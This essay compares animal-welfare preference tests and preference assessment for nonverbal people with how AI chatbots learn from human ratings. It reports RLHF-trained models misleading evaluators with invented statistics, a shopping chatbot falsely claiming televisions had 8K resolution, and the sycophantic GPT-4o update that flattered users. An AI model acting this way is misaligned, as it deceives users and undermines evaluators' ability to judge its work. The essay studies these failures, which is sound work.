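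The reflective side of this model isn't the same as liking. A person may enjoy every post and still think the evening wasted, or find a news report unpleasant and be glad to have read it. But the model and the rat experiments both imply that we can't tell from behaviour alone how much of it comes from a pull the person wouldn't endorse.

### Asking people what they want to see

An obvious remedy is to ask people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried this with about 800 Twitter users in 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2025). For each user, they collected tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked, mainly by predicting engagement, and the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

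Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets, so engagement did contain some information about what they wanted. But they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, which were angrier and more hostile to the other political side. They said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. A hostile tweet can be hard to scroll past, and a system that learns from replies and clicks will then supply more of them.

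The researchers also worked out what each person would have seen if a feed had ranked the same tweets by that person's stated preferences. That feed would have contained less anger and hostility. But it would also have shown people fewer tweets from the other political side, because they tended to say they didn't want them. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets that people had rated equally, the feed became less hostile without removing as many tweets from the other side.

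Nobody used this feed, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been happier with it after a month. Stated preferences can also be unreliable. People may say they want serious news because it sounds responsible, and the cocaine users gave sincere but wrong answers about which button they preferred. Still, surveying people about each tweet provided information that their clicks didn't. Similarly, in the dopamine experiments, the rats' facial expressions revealed a difference that measuring effort alone would have missed.

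## When the preferred option does harm or fails to help

An option can be bad for someone who both wants and enjoys it. A rat may rush to eat sweet, poisoned bait and like the taste. A researcher who measured wanting by the rat's effort and liking by its facial reactions would find both, and could wrongly conclude that the bait was good for the rat.

Animals' choices usually protect their health, according to Fraser and Matthews. In surroundings like those where a species evolved, natural selection and normal development should produce preferences that help an animal survive and breed. These preferences can fail to protect animals when people put them in surroundings their ancestors never experienced, or breed them to have different bodies and appetites.

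### Harms that the chooser can't detect

Many species of fish swim away from water polluted with copper, which protects them from harm. But fish generally don't avoid phenol or selenium, even at levels that seriously injure or kill them. Fraser and Matthews presume that fish never developed the ability to detect these pollutants. If a researcher let these fish choose between clean water and water containing phenol, the fish might well spend equal time in each. The test would correctly show that they had no preference, but it wouldn't help the researcher decide whether phenol is safe.

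Animals can also notice a difference between foods without connecting it to the harm. Rats quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food by its flavour, but not if it differs from safe food only in colour or pellet size. They can presumably tell the pellets apart, but they don't readily link feeling ill to how their food looked. Chickens, however, can link a food's colour to relief from pain. *A user's guide to animal welfare science* (Dawkins, 2005) describes broiler chickens offered two foods of different colours, one of which contained a painkiller. Lame birds learned to choose the colour with the painkiller, while healthy birds had no preference. An experimenter who tested rats in the same way might wrongly conclude that they didn't want the drug.

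Fraser and Matthews think the best safeguard is to offer animals the kinds of choices their species probably evolved to make and they are used to making. This makes the results more trustworthy, but it leaves many questions a farmer might have unanswered, such as whether a new disinfectant is safe.

People who rate AI responses can miss harms in both ways. They may not notice an error, or they may suffer its effects without tracing them to the chatbot, as when a faulty spreadsheet formula produces a wrong total weeks later. Unlike fish that swim into phenol, raters can also make the harm harder to detect through their choices. High-scoring responses become more common with training, so if raters penalise obvious errors and miss subtle ones, training can favour responses whose errors are harder to see.

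An early experiment seemed to show this happening. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the answers were correct. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

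| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more of the model's answers after its training, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In one example, the model defended a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The model's programs became harder to read but often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote for them.

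These figures no longer look reliable. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They think the bugs may largely explain a significant part of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the table is a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF does so.

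*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading someone with true statements. Satisfaction and misleading language can therefore rise together, but this doesn't show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings, since training may also have made the responses clearer or more polished.

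### Costs that come after the choice

Ian Duncan, an early critic of preference tests, gave an example in 1978 of animals whose choices may not reflect unpleasant consequences that come later. A hen that enters a trap-nest to lay an egg can't leave until a handler releases her. She may spend several hours without food, water or company, yet hens keep using these nests. Duncan argued that this doesn't show that hens don't mind being trapped, or that they want a nest enough to put up with it, because a hen may enter in response to her urge to lay, without taking into account what happens next.

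A hen has to push a weighted door before she gets in, so she knows how much effort it takes. A trap-nest confines her after she enters, so her choice reflects the confinement only if she anticipates it.

Duncan doubted that animals could weigh the long-term consequences of their decisions as people do. Abeyesinghe, Nicol and colleagues tested this over much shorter periods in *Can domestic fowl, Gallus gallus domesticus, show self-control?* (2005). Hens pecked one key to get 3 seconds with food after a 2-second wait, or another to get 7 seconds with food after a 6-second wait. A new trial normally began every 60 seconds whichever key they chose, so choosing the longer wait would have more than doubled their feeding time. The hens still tended to choose the shorter wait.

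In a second experiment, new hens also preferred the shorter wait when the alternative was 22 seconds with food after a 22-second wait. But when they could get 22 seconds with food after waiting only 6 seconds, they clearly preferred to wait. The hens could therefore take a later reward into account, but they seem to have valued it less the longer they had to wait. A common formula for this is

V = A/(1 + kD)

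where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k is how steeply its value falls. The table uses feeding time as the size of the reward and sets k to 2 as an illustration.

| Wait | Time with food | Value when k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.60 |
| 6 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.54 |
| 22 seconds | 22 seconds | 0.49 |
| 6 seconds | 22 seconds | 1.69 |

Any discount rate k above 1 predicts all three of the hens' preferences. If hens discounted costs just as steeply, the prospect of being trapped would hardly affect a decision made ten minutes earlier. But the experiment tested seconds of waiting for food, not hours of confinement. It is evidence that hens have some foresight, but it doesn't show that they foresee being trapped.

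People can look much further ahead, but a rating at the end of a conversation still depends on what they expect to happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of product features, while the shoppers had to ask about them. One shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three available had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did.

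Suppose a suitable television is worth +1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one −1. A shopper who thinks the television has a probability p of being suitable expects a value of 2p − 1. If the chatbot makes the shopper 95% sure that an unsuitable television is suitable, the shopper expects a value of 0.9 but gets −1. The chatbot can therefore improve its rating by changing what the shopper believes, without finding a better television.

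Liang and colleagues proposed collecting ratings in hindsight. After the shopper decides, a separate language model simulates the outcome, and the rater sees it before giving feedback. The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so making the outcome sound better than it is doesn't raise the chatbot's rating. The researchers argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot can't influence the simulation's mistakes.

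The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, using a language model to simulate the shoppers and raters. They then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

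| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The researchers scored a decision −1 if the product failed the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored below 0 on average, so they did worse than if they had bought nothing. A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

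This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a lot, but shopping suits the method unusually well. The researchers assigned the requirements, and buyers could find out immediately whether a product met them. Advice about changing careers may take years to judge, and the outcome will depend on much else. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated situations will need other kinds of simulation. People who bought nothing also learned nothing new before their second rating, so someone whom the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower the chatbot's rating. Hindsight helps only if the rater sees the outcome that matters. If a simulation reveals a television's resolution but not its fire risk, the rater, like the fish, can't take the danger into account.

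### Benefits that animals don't work for

Animals may also put little effort into getting something that would help them. In *If You Knew What Was Good For You!*, Elmore, Garner and colleagues (2012) tested pregnant sows that lived in bare stalls. The sows could press a panel to enter another stall, which contained a rubber mat, a cotton rope, extra food or an empty trough. The researchers raised the number of presses required over time and recorded the most that each sow would make. The sows worked hardest for food, and the researchers found no difference in how hard they worked for the mat and the empty trough.

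Yet mats do seem good for sows. In *The impact of environmentally enriched housing on sow motivation, behavior and welfare*, Elmore compared group-housed sows with and without mats. Those with mats spent more time lying on their sides, which probably means they were more comfortable. They also had fewer or less severe skin lesions, and stood up and lay down more often, perhaps because they slipped less or felt less pain. Lameness didn't change, but the trial was probably too short for mats to affect it.

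A sow may not connect a mat with having fewer sores days later, just as a rat doesn't connect a pellet's colour with being ill. Franks points out that researchers can easily test whether a zebrafish wants to eat bloodworms, but not whether it wants to feel healthy. Similarly, they can offer a sow a mat but not comfort itself, and she may want to be comfortable without knowing that the mat will help.

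The setting may also explain the result, since the mats helped sows in group pens, but the sows that showed little interest in them were alone in stalls. Elmore, Garner and colleagues report in *The Value of Environmental Enrichments to Gestating Sows* that sows in a group pen did prefer the mats. Sows in stalls worked at the panel for a trough of compost, so the test could detect interest in things other than food. The experiment therefore shows that sows may not work for something beneficial in a particular setting, not that they never value mats.

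Dawkins gives a reason to think that an animal's wants matter even when they don't lead it to something useful. A healthy animal with no predators nearby may still badly want to hide, because its ancestors survived by fearing open spaces. Cover won't make it safer, but without cover it may be afraid. Dawkins therefore judges welfare by whether the animal is healthy and whether it has what it wants.

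On this view, a farmer should provide cover, because it satisfies a want and does no harm. The farmer shouldn't give a dog all the food it wants if that would make the dog ill. The mats improve the sows' health, so the sows' lack of interest in them is a reason to add compost rather than to remove the mats.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Praise can comfort people even if it has no further use, just as cover can comfort an animal that is already safe. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's compliments about a poem they wrote for fun probably loses nothing. But the same compliments could do harm if they persuade the person to quit a job to write poetry. Honest criticism might then help more, though the person may not want to hear it.

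*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of comparisons from a data set published by Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. The paper also cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which models supported either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose version they received. Two people who consult a chatbot about the same quarrel may both come away pleased and more certain that the other is wrong.

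*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in preference data can lead to a change in a model's behaviour. The standard theory of RLHF shows how a small bias could have a large effect. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of choosing one response over another by

exp((difference in score)/β)

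where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters prefer agreement to an equally good correction 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives agreement a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that used to agree half the time would now agree about 88% of the time. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the example shows that a model can become much more agreeable than its raters' preferences would suggest.

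Recent experiments with users don't isolate the effect of flattery. People preferred the more sycophantic PRISM-X models to a generic one, but not necessarily because of the flattery. The month-long trial compared warmer and colder chatbots, and a warm chatbot can still tell someone they are wrong.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

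Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it said the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This is OpenAI's own account rather than a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

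OpenAI had some warning. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", although their instructions didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. The company released the update because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different people. The users' ratings may have been sincere, but someone can press thumbs-up on encouragement to send an angry email before finding out how the recipient takes it.

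People giving ratings in hindsight might catch the angry email, but they would miss flattery that has no clear outcome. Someone wrongly told they were right in a quarrel may never find out. Liang and colleagues found that hindsight training reduced their models' score on a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, only from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate feedback raised it to 0.700.

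### Who may overrule a preference

Fraser and Matthews retell the legend of Saint Francis and the wolf of Gubbio. The wolf had been terrorising the town, and Francis offered it a home there and regular meals if it gave up its wild ways. It accepted and lived happily for some time, then fled in misery because town life didn't suit its nature. They add that Francis could supposedly talk with animals. He could have explained the drawbacks to the wolf and asked again after a month. A farmer can't do that with a flock of hens.

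People already control captive animals' food, water and housing, so they have to make decisions for them. Often this doesn't require overruling a preference. Keeping phenol out of a tank takes away nothing that the fish want, and an ordinary nest gives a hen somewhere to lay without trapping her. But sometimes an animal wants something that would harm it, as when a dog wants chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs. An owner can't explain this to the dog, so withholding the chocolate is the only way to protect it.

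Correcting a person's mistaken choice often helps them get what they wanted. A rater who approves a faulty program presumably wanted one that works, so a developer who marks the program as wrong is helping the rater. But sometimes a person knows the facts and still chooses what the developer thinks is bad for them. A writer might know that a chatbot praises everything and still want the encouragement, because they would stop writing without it. To overrule that choice, the developer would have to claim to know better than the writer what matters in the writer's life.

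The case for overruling is therefore weaker for adults who can understand the consequences and change their minds. Telling them what they missed and asking again addresses the mistake and leaves the decision with them. It also produces better evidence than a developer's guess about what they would want. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, participants lowered their ratings once they knew the outcome, so the researchers didn't have to decide that the first ratings were too high.

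Informing people and asking again has limits. A child, or someone in a mental health crisis, may not be able to use the information when it matters. Some harms are irreversible. Some also fall on other people, such as the customers of a company that relies on faulty code, and even a well-informed adult can't consent on the customers' behalf. The person asking can also cheat by repeating the question until they get the answer they want or, if they profit from flattery, by never asking.

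A chatbot developer also has to choose how the system behaves before users have said anything. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the company withdrew the update, noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. Making the default less flattering is much milder than refusing to flatter anyone, as long as people who want praise can still ask for it.

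## When the observer's assumptions fill the gaps

A chatbot's default tone is a guess about what people want. A few choices from a user improve the guess, but most of it still isn't based on those choices. If someone picks the gentler of two comments on a poem, the system has to make an assumption about whether they would also want gentle comments on a business plan. More choices could settle that, but no number of choices can show how people's wants lead to their choices, so the system has to make an assumption about that too.

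### Opposite wants, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by dividing a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores actions by how much the person wants them. The planner turns those scores into behaviour and includes all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts from it.

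Suppose a café offers Tom tea or coffee every morning, and he takes tea 88% of the time. With two options, the formula that the robot used in the peanut example becomes

P(tea) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × g))

where g is how much more Tom values tea than coffee, and β is how reliably he picks the option he values more. A negative β means that he tends to pick the one he values less.

| Account of Tom | g | β | P(tea) |
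|---|---|---|---|
| Likes tea and usually chooses well | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Likes tea much more but chooses more erratically | 4 | 0.5 | 88% |
| Likes coffee and usually chooses badly | −1 | −2 | 88% |

Watching Tom for ten years would give a better estimate of the 88%, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows, because his choices depend only on β times g. Given those choices, assuming that β is positive amounts to assuming that Tom likes tea.

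More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour, because an observer can always assume that the person's planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Whatever a system then does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits everything the person has done.

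Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not single out the sensible account of Tom. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Turning the sensible account into the reversed one takes two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. Some useless accounts are among the shortest of all, such as one in which Tom wants nothing and just does what he does. They conjecture that a realistic account of a person is much longer than these, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results on simplicity assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

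Nobody seriously believes that Tom hates tea. Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about sensible behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. The proof also applies to asking Tom, because his answer is behaviour too, and a perverse Tom might say the opposite of what he means. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is easy to accept, so the proof is a poor reason to stop asking them.

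The observer's assumptions cause more trouble when two accounts of the same behaviour are believable. Someone who works through lunch every day may prefer work to lunch, or may intend to stop each day and not manage it. Duncan's trap-nests raised the same kind of doubt about hens. In each case the behaviour fits both accounts, which differ over whether the person or hen is making one particular mistake.

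Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss alternatives to the usual assumption that people's errors are random. Developers could build in a list of known biases, but the system will misread people if the list omits an important one. Developers could instead have the system learn people's biases along with their preferences, but without limits on which biases are possible, it runs into the same problem as with the reversed Tom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating many biases as reasonable shortcuts for people with limited time and mental capacity. Researchers can test this kind of assumption to some extent by giving people tasks with a known goal, such as winning a game, and recording their mistakes. But they still have to assume that people make similar mistakes when nobody else knows their goal.

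### What researchers think to ask animals

Assumptions affect animal research before anyone collects data. Franks points out that an option effectively has a value of zero until an experimenter thinks to include it. The hens' choices could show that the experts were wrong about wire floors only because Hughes and Black put that wire in the cage.

Franks describes an unwritten rule that she calls the "constraints of the system". Researchers mostly test things that a farm or laboratory could add to its existing housing. They rarely ask whether animals want to mate or protect their young, and never ask whether animals want to leave captivity. The rule has a practical justification, since a farmer can add straw but may be unable to free the animals. But people may later mistake the list of things researchers tested for a list of the things animals want.

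Franks also thinks that modern life inclines people to think more about objects, such as food and bedding, than about activities, such as learning and choosing. Researchers who share this habit will run many experiments on bedding and few on learning, so the published evidence will seem to confirm that bedding is what matters.

Assumptions also affect how researchers interpret the results. Many start by assuming that animals want whatever they would have in the wild. Yet both captive and wild rodents are strongly motivated to use running wheels, even though running in place is unnatural. A defender of the assumption can reply that the desire to run is natural. That may be true, but the assumption would have fit the results just as well if rodents had ignored the wheel, so it gives little guidance on what to test next.

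Even a clear choice can mislead an observer who is wrong about what the animal is choosing. Franks cites experiments in which animals sometimes picked a food they were known to dislike. Further tests suggested that they wanted something other than the food, such as a feeling of control or information about the options. An observer who assumed they chose by taste would have misjudged their tastes, much as an observer could with Tom.

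Franks and her colleagues have their own model, in which animals want to learn about and control their surroundings, as well as get good things and avoid bad ones. It points to experiments that others have neglected, but it would miss things too. She mainly recommends that researchers state their model openly, so that other people can see what it leaves out.

### Preference tests for people who can't speak

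People with profound intellectual disabilities are often in a similar position to these animals. Many have few or no words, so others have to work out what they like. Therapists need to know what a person likes because they teach new skills by rewarding an action with something the person enjoys, and because people's days go better when they include things they like.

*Integrating Caregiver Report With a Systematic Choice Assessment to Enhance Reinforcer Identification* (Fisher, Piazza and colleagues, 1996) describes how the tests developed. In 1985, Pace and colleagues presented 16 items one at a time, including a mirror, coffee grounds, juice, an ice pack and a hug. They counted how often the person reached for the item, smiled at it, handled it or consumed it, and classed an item as highly preferred if the person approached it on more than 80% of trials.

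Some people approach nearly everything, so this test can't rank their preferences. In *A Comparison of Two Approaches for Identifying Reinforcers* (1992), Fisher and others therefore presented two items at once and gave the person only the one they approached first. Testing all 120 pairs of 16 items takes about an hour. The paired test separated the items more clearly and better predicted which would work as rewards.

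The paired test also deals with one problem of forced choice, because it can record that a person wanted neither item, which most comparisons of chatbot responses can't. If the person approaches neither item, the therapist lets them try both and offers the pair again. If they still approach neither, the therapist takes both away.

A person who reaches for something may not be willing to work for it, so therapists run a further test. Fisher and colleagues put two chairs in a room, or marked two squares on the floor for children who resisted sitting. When there was nothing to gain from sitting in the chairs, five young people spent on average less than 10% of their time in them. The researchers then placed a different item beside each chair and let the person have it for as long as they stayed there. All five spent more time in the chairs, and the researchers could see which item drew them.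 They randomly reassigned the items to the chairs in each session, in case someone just liked the left-hand chair.

These tests assume that wanting something leads to movement, which isn't true of everyone. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, reproduces the abstract of a study in which three people approached an item at least 80% of the time but didn't respond to it as a reward. No one in a group with long-standing training difficulties responded to it as a reward either, and that group also differed from the others in how much they moved and how quickly they responded. A person who can barely move may have strong preferences that a count of reaches will miss, so a lack of reaching is weak evidence that they don't care.

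### How much carers know

The older way to find out what people with profound disabilities liked was to ask the staff who looked after them. Green, Reid and colleagues (1988), in *Identifying Reinforcers for Persons with Profound Handicaps*, compared staff opinion with systematic observation of seven people and found that the two didn't match. When they then used some of the items as rewards in teaching five of those people, items that the people had consistently approached usually worked, but items that only the staff had picked did not.

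Fisher and colleagues tested family carers, who might be expected to know more. The participants were six children and teenagers, five with their mothers and one with the grandmother who had raised them. The carers ranked 16 standard items by how much they thought the child would like them, and the children then chose between the items two at a time. The correlation between the carers' rankings and the children's choices was only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. For items the carers had suggested themselves, it was 0.32. Very roughly, a carer guessing which of two items the child would prefer would be right 56% of the time for the standard items and 61% for the carer's own suggestions, compared with 50% by chance.

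Yet the carers' lists were valuable. In the test with the chairs, the researchers compared each child's favourite from the standard list with their favourite from the carer's list, and all five children came to favour the carer's item. The interviews had taken only 15 to 20 minutes. Carers were asked for details as well as names, so they might describe something no researcher would have put on a standard list, such as smooth peanut butter on lightly toasted bread, or watching *The Price Is Right* in an Orioles baseball cap.

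The carers were therefore much better at suggesting options than at ranking them. The researchers tested only five children, at one point in their lives, but the finding suggests a sensible division of labour. People who know someone well can suggest what to offer, and that person's own choices can show which options they like best.

Later work also supports checking what carers say. Reid and colleagues (1999), in *A systematic evaluation of preferences identified through person-centered planning*, tested items that planning meetings had listed as preferred by four people with profound multiple disabilities. A third of the items were strong preferences, 42% were moderate ones, and the remaining quarter were neither. Two of the four people frequently avoided some of the items their plans listed. Jeglum, Melanson and O'Brien (2023), in *Evaluating convergent validity between RAISD and MSWO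 rankings across informants*, used the interview from the 1996 study with carers, teachers and the adolescents themselves, and found that the answers rarely agreed with observed choices. Some of the answers came from the adolescents, so part of the mismatch may reflect a difference between what people say they like and what they choose, rather than carers' ignorance.

People with dementia can often still say what they want, so researchers can check a carer's guess against the person's own words. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which relatives or others predicted which medical treatments someone would choose. Median agreement was 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%.

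Whether 71% is good depends on how often a stranger would guess right. In *Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, 98% of people with early dementia wanted antibiotics if they needed them in their current state of health, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right about nearly everyone. Opinion was more divided on tube feeding, which 65% wanted, and the carers predicted those answers no better than chance.

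Group totals can also hide how little a guesser knows about individuals. In the same study, 37% of the people with dementia wanted tube feeding in advanced cancer, and 37% of carers predicted that the person they cared for would want it. The totals would have matched just as well if every carer had guessed at random, saying "yes" 37% of the time, but their guesses would have been right only about 53% of the time (0.37² + 0.63²).

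Carers seem to predict a person's preferences better when they have heard from the person. In one study in the review, with 50 pairs of patients and relatives, accuracy was 29% higher when the two had already discussed the patient's preferences. Families that talk about such things may also be closer in other ways, so the discussion may not explain the whole difference. In another study, people who listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher made better predictions than people who hadn't.

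Sometimes nobody knows what a person likes, including the person. *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* describes a woman called Dorothy who said she liked drawing. Her carers said the same and added arts and crafts. When she could choose between activities, a puzzle was among her favourites, though neither she nor her carers had said she especially liked puzzles.

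### Facilitated communication

A carer who ranks toys for a child knows the ranking is a guess, but helpers in facilitated communication made guesses without knowing it. The helper, or facilitator, supports the hand or arm of a person with little or no speech while the person types. Around 1990, the method seemed to show that many autistic people thought to be unable to use language could write full sentences.

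*Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on a website critical of the method, describes a test that Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz published in 1993. They worked at a centre in Schenectady, New York, where staff had enthusiastically adopted the method, and they expected to find evidence that it worked. They chose twelve clients who could reliably type at least single words with help. Nine reportedly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The clients' nine helpers firmly believed in the method.

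The clients had to name pictures of familiar objects. A screen kept the client and helper from seeing each other's pictures. In some trials only the client saw a picture, in some both saw the same picture, and in some they saw different pictures without the helper knowing that they differed. In other trials the clients typed without physical help.

Judges who weren't familiar with the method scored 180 trials and found no clear case in which a typed answer matched a picture that only the client had seen. Some answers were unintelligible, some were real words unrelated to the client's picture, and others matched the picture that the helper had seen. The helpers seem not to have known that they were controlling the typing, and the results devastated them.

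The trials with different pictures showed whether the helper or the client was answering, which years of conversation hadn't. When both see a key, the word "key" could come from either of them. The typed word shows whose answer it is only when they see different things, such as a key for the client and a cup for the helper.

Before the test, the researchers asked the clients for consent, and every client agreed by typing with a helper. The researchers knew that the helpers might have written these answers, so they also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee. They wrote that text produced by the method was unlikely to contradict the helpers' assumptions about the method. For example, if a helper doubted the typing and asked the client "Is this really you?", the helper would also have typed the reply.

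*Facilitated communication and authorship*, a systematic review, looked only at experiments that tested who was writing. It concluded that the helpers write the messages and that the method has no validity. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* disputes part of this. It analysed the style of facilitated texts and found traces of both the client and the helper, which suggests that clients aren't entirely passive. But the analysis can't separate their contributions sentence by sentence, and it doesn't show who decided what to say. Anyone who wants to find out where a client would like to live needs to know who decided, and the picture trials tested that directly.

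### Guessing one user's wants from other people's

A chatbot that adapts to its users has to do something like what the carers did, because it has a few signals from one person and a lot of information about everyone else. Reward models already fill gaps in human judgments by scoring a new response according to how people judged similar ones. A system that adapts to individuals also fills gaps in its information about a new user by treating them like others who seem similar.

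Bayes' rule shows how much of the answer comes from each source. Suppose a chatbot has to guess whether a user wants blunt or gentle criticism, and sees the user choose between pairs of replies. In the three-day retest described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices. If each choice matches a stable preference with probability a, two choices agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.68 when a is 0.8. Each blunt reply the user picks then multiplies the odds that they prefer bluntness by four (0.8/0.2).

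The table gives the probability that the user prefers bluntness, depending on what the system believed about people like them to begin with.

| Blunt replies chosen in a row | Half of similar people prefer gentle | 80% prefer gentle | 95% prefer gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 46% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 77% |

A user in the last column has to choose bluntness three times in a row before the system infers that they probably want it. A user in the first column would get blunt criticism after one such choice. As with Tom, the same behaviour leads to opposite conclusions because the observer started from different assumptions.

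If 95% of similar people prefer gentleness, the system is right to be slow, because a single blunt choice is more likely to be a slip than a sign of an unusual taste. But the figure might come from a stereotype. A language model could pick up the idea that older people dislike bluntness from its training text, and apply it to a user who mentions a grandchild. Suppose only 60% of older people actually prefer gentleness. After one blunt choice, the system should then estimate a 73% chance that the user wants bluntness, but because it assumes the 95% figure, it would estimate 17%.

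Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether this is happening. In a group where 95% prefer gentleness, a system that ignores each user's choice and always guesses "gentle" is right 95% of the time but wrong about everyone who wants bluntness. To find out whether the system has learned anything about individuals, a developer should compare its accuracy with the accuracy of guessing from the group alone, as with the antibiotics, and report results separately for people whose tastes are unusual for their group.

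A system should still consider what other people want. Without that information, it would have to guess at random for every new user, and the carers' lists show how useful outside knowledge can be for suggesting things to try.

### Choosing what to ask

A system can also ask people about their preferences. Since people won't answer many questions, a common approach is to pick the question whose answer should reduce the system's uncertainty the most. If there are 16 equally likely sets of preferences and answers are perfectly reliable, four yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining sets are enough, while checking the sets one at a time could take 15.

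With the less reliable choices in the example above, the information gained from a question depends heavily on the system's existing estimate of what the user wants. One choice between a blunt and a gentle reply provides about 0.28 bits of information (a fair coin toss provides 1) if the system assigns equal probability to the user wanting either. It provides about 0.06 bits if the system assigns a 95% probability to the user wanting gentleness. In that case, by the system's own estimate, it would learn more by asking about something else.

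This is efficient when the 95% figure is correct. When it isn't, the system skips the question that would correct it, just as people don't test an animal's interest in something they assume it doesn't want. The error is also hard to notice, because the answers to the questions the system does ask may all be accurate.

Developers could use a few questions to check preferences that the system already predicts with high confidence. They could also ask open questions, such as "What do people usually get wrong about what you want?" The answers are harder to score than a choice between two replies. But like the interview with the carers, they can reveal something nobody had listed, and a chatbot can ask the person directly.

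### Changing the evidence

The picture trials suggest a way to test whether a system is describing a user or just people like them. A tester can change what the system knows about the user's choices, keep everything else the same, and see whether its answer changes.

A developer could first give the system only a user's background, such as age and country, and record its prediction. The developer would then add the user's own choices, and after that replace them with the choices of someone from the same background who has different tastes. If all three predictions are the same, the system is relying on the background. The developer could also keep the user's choices the same and change only the stated age. Any change in the prediction would then come from the system's assumptions about age.

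The test works best on people who differ from their group. When a user wants what the system would have guessed anyway, a correct answer could reflect either the user's preference or the system's guess, just as a correct answer could come from either the client or the helper when both see the same picture. For the same reason, showing that users prefer an adapted chatbot to a generic one isn't enough. The flattery of the PRISM-X models, for example, might please almost anyone. A better comparison would be with a chatbot adapted to a different user. If people like that one just as much, the adaptation has little to do with them personally.

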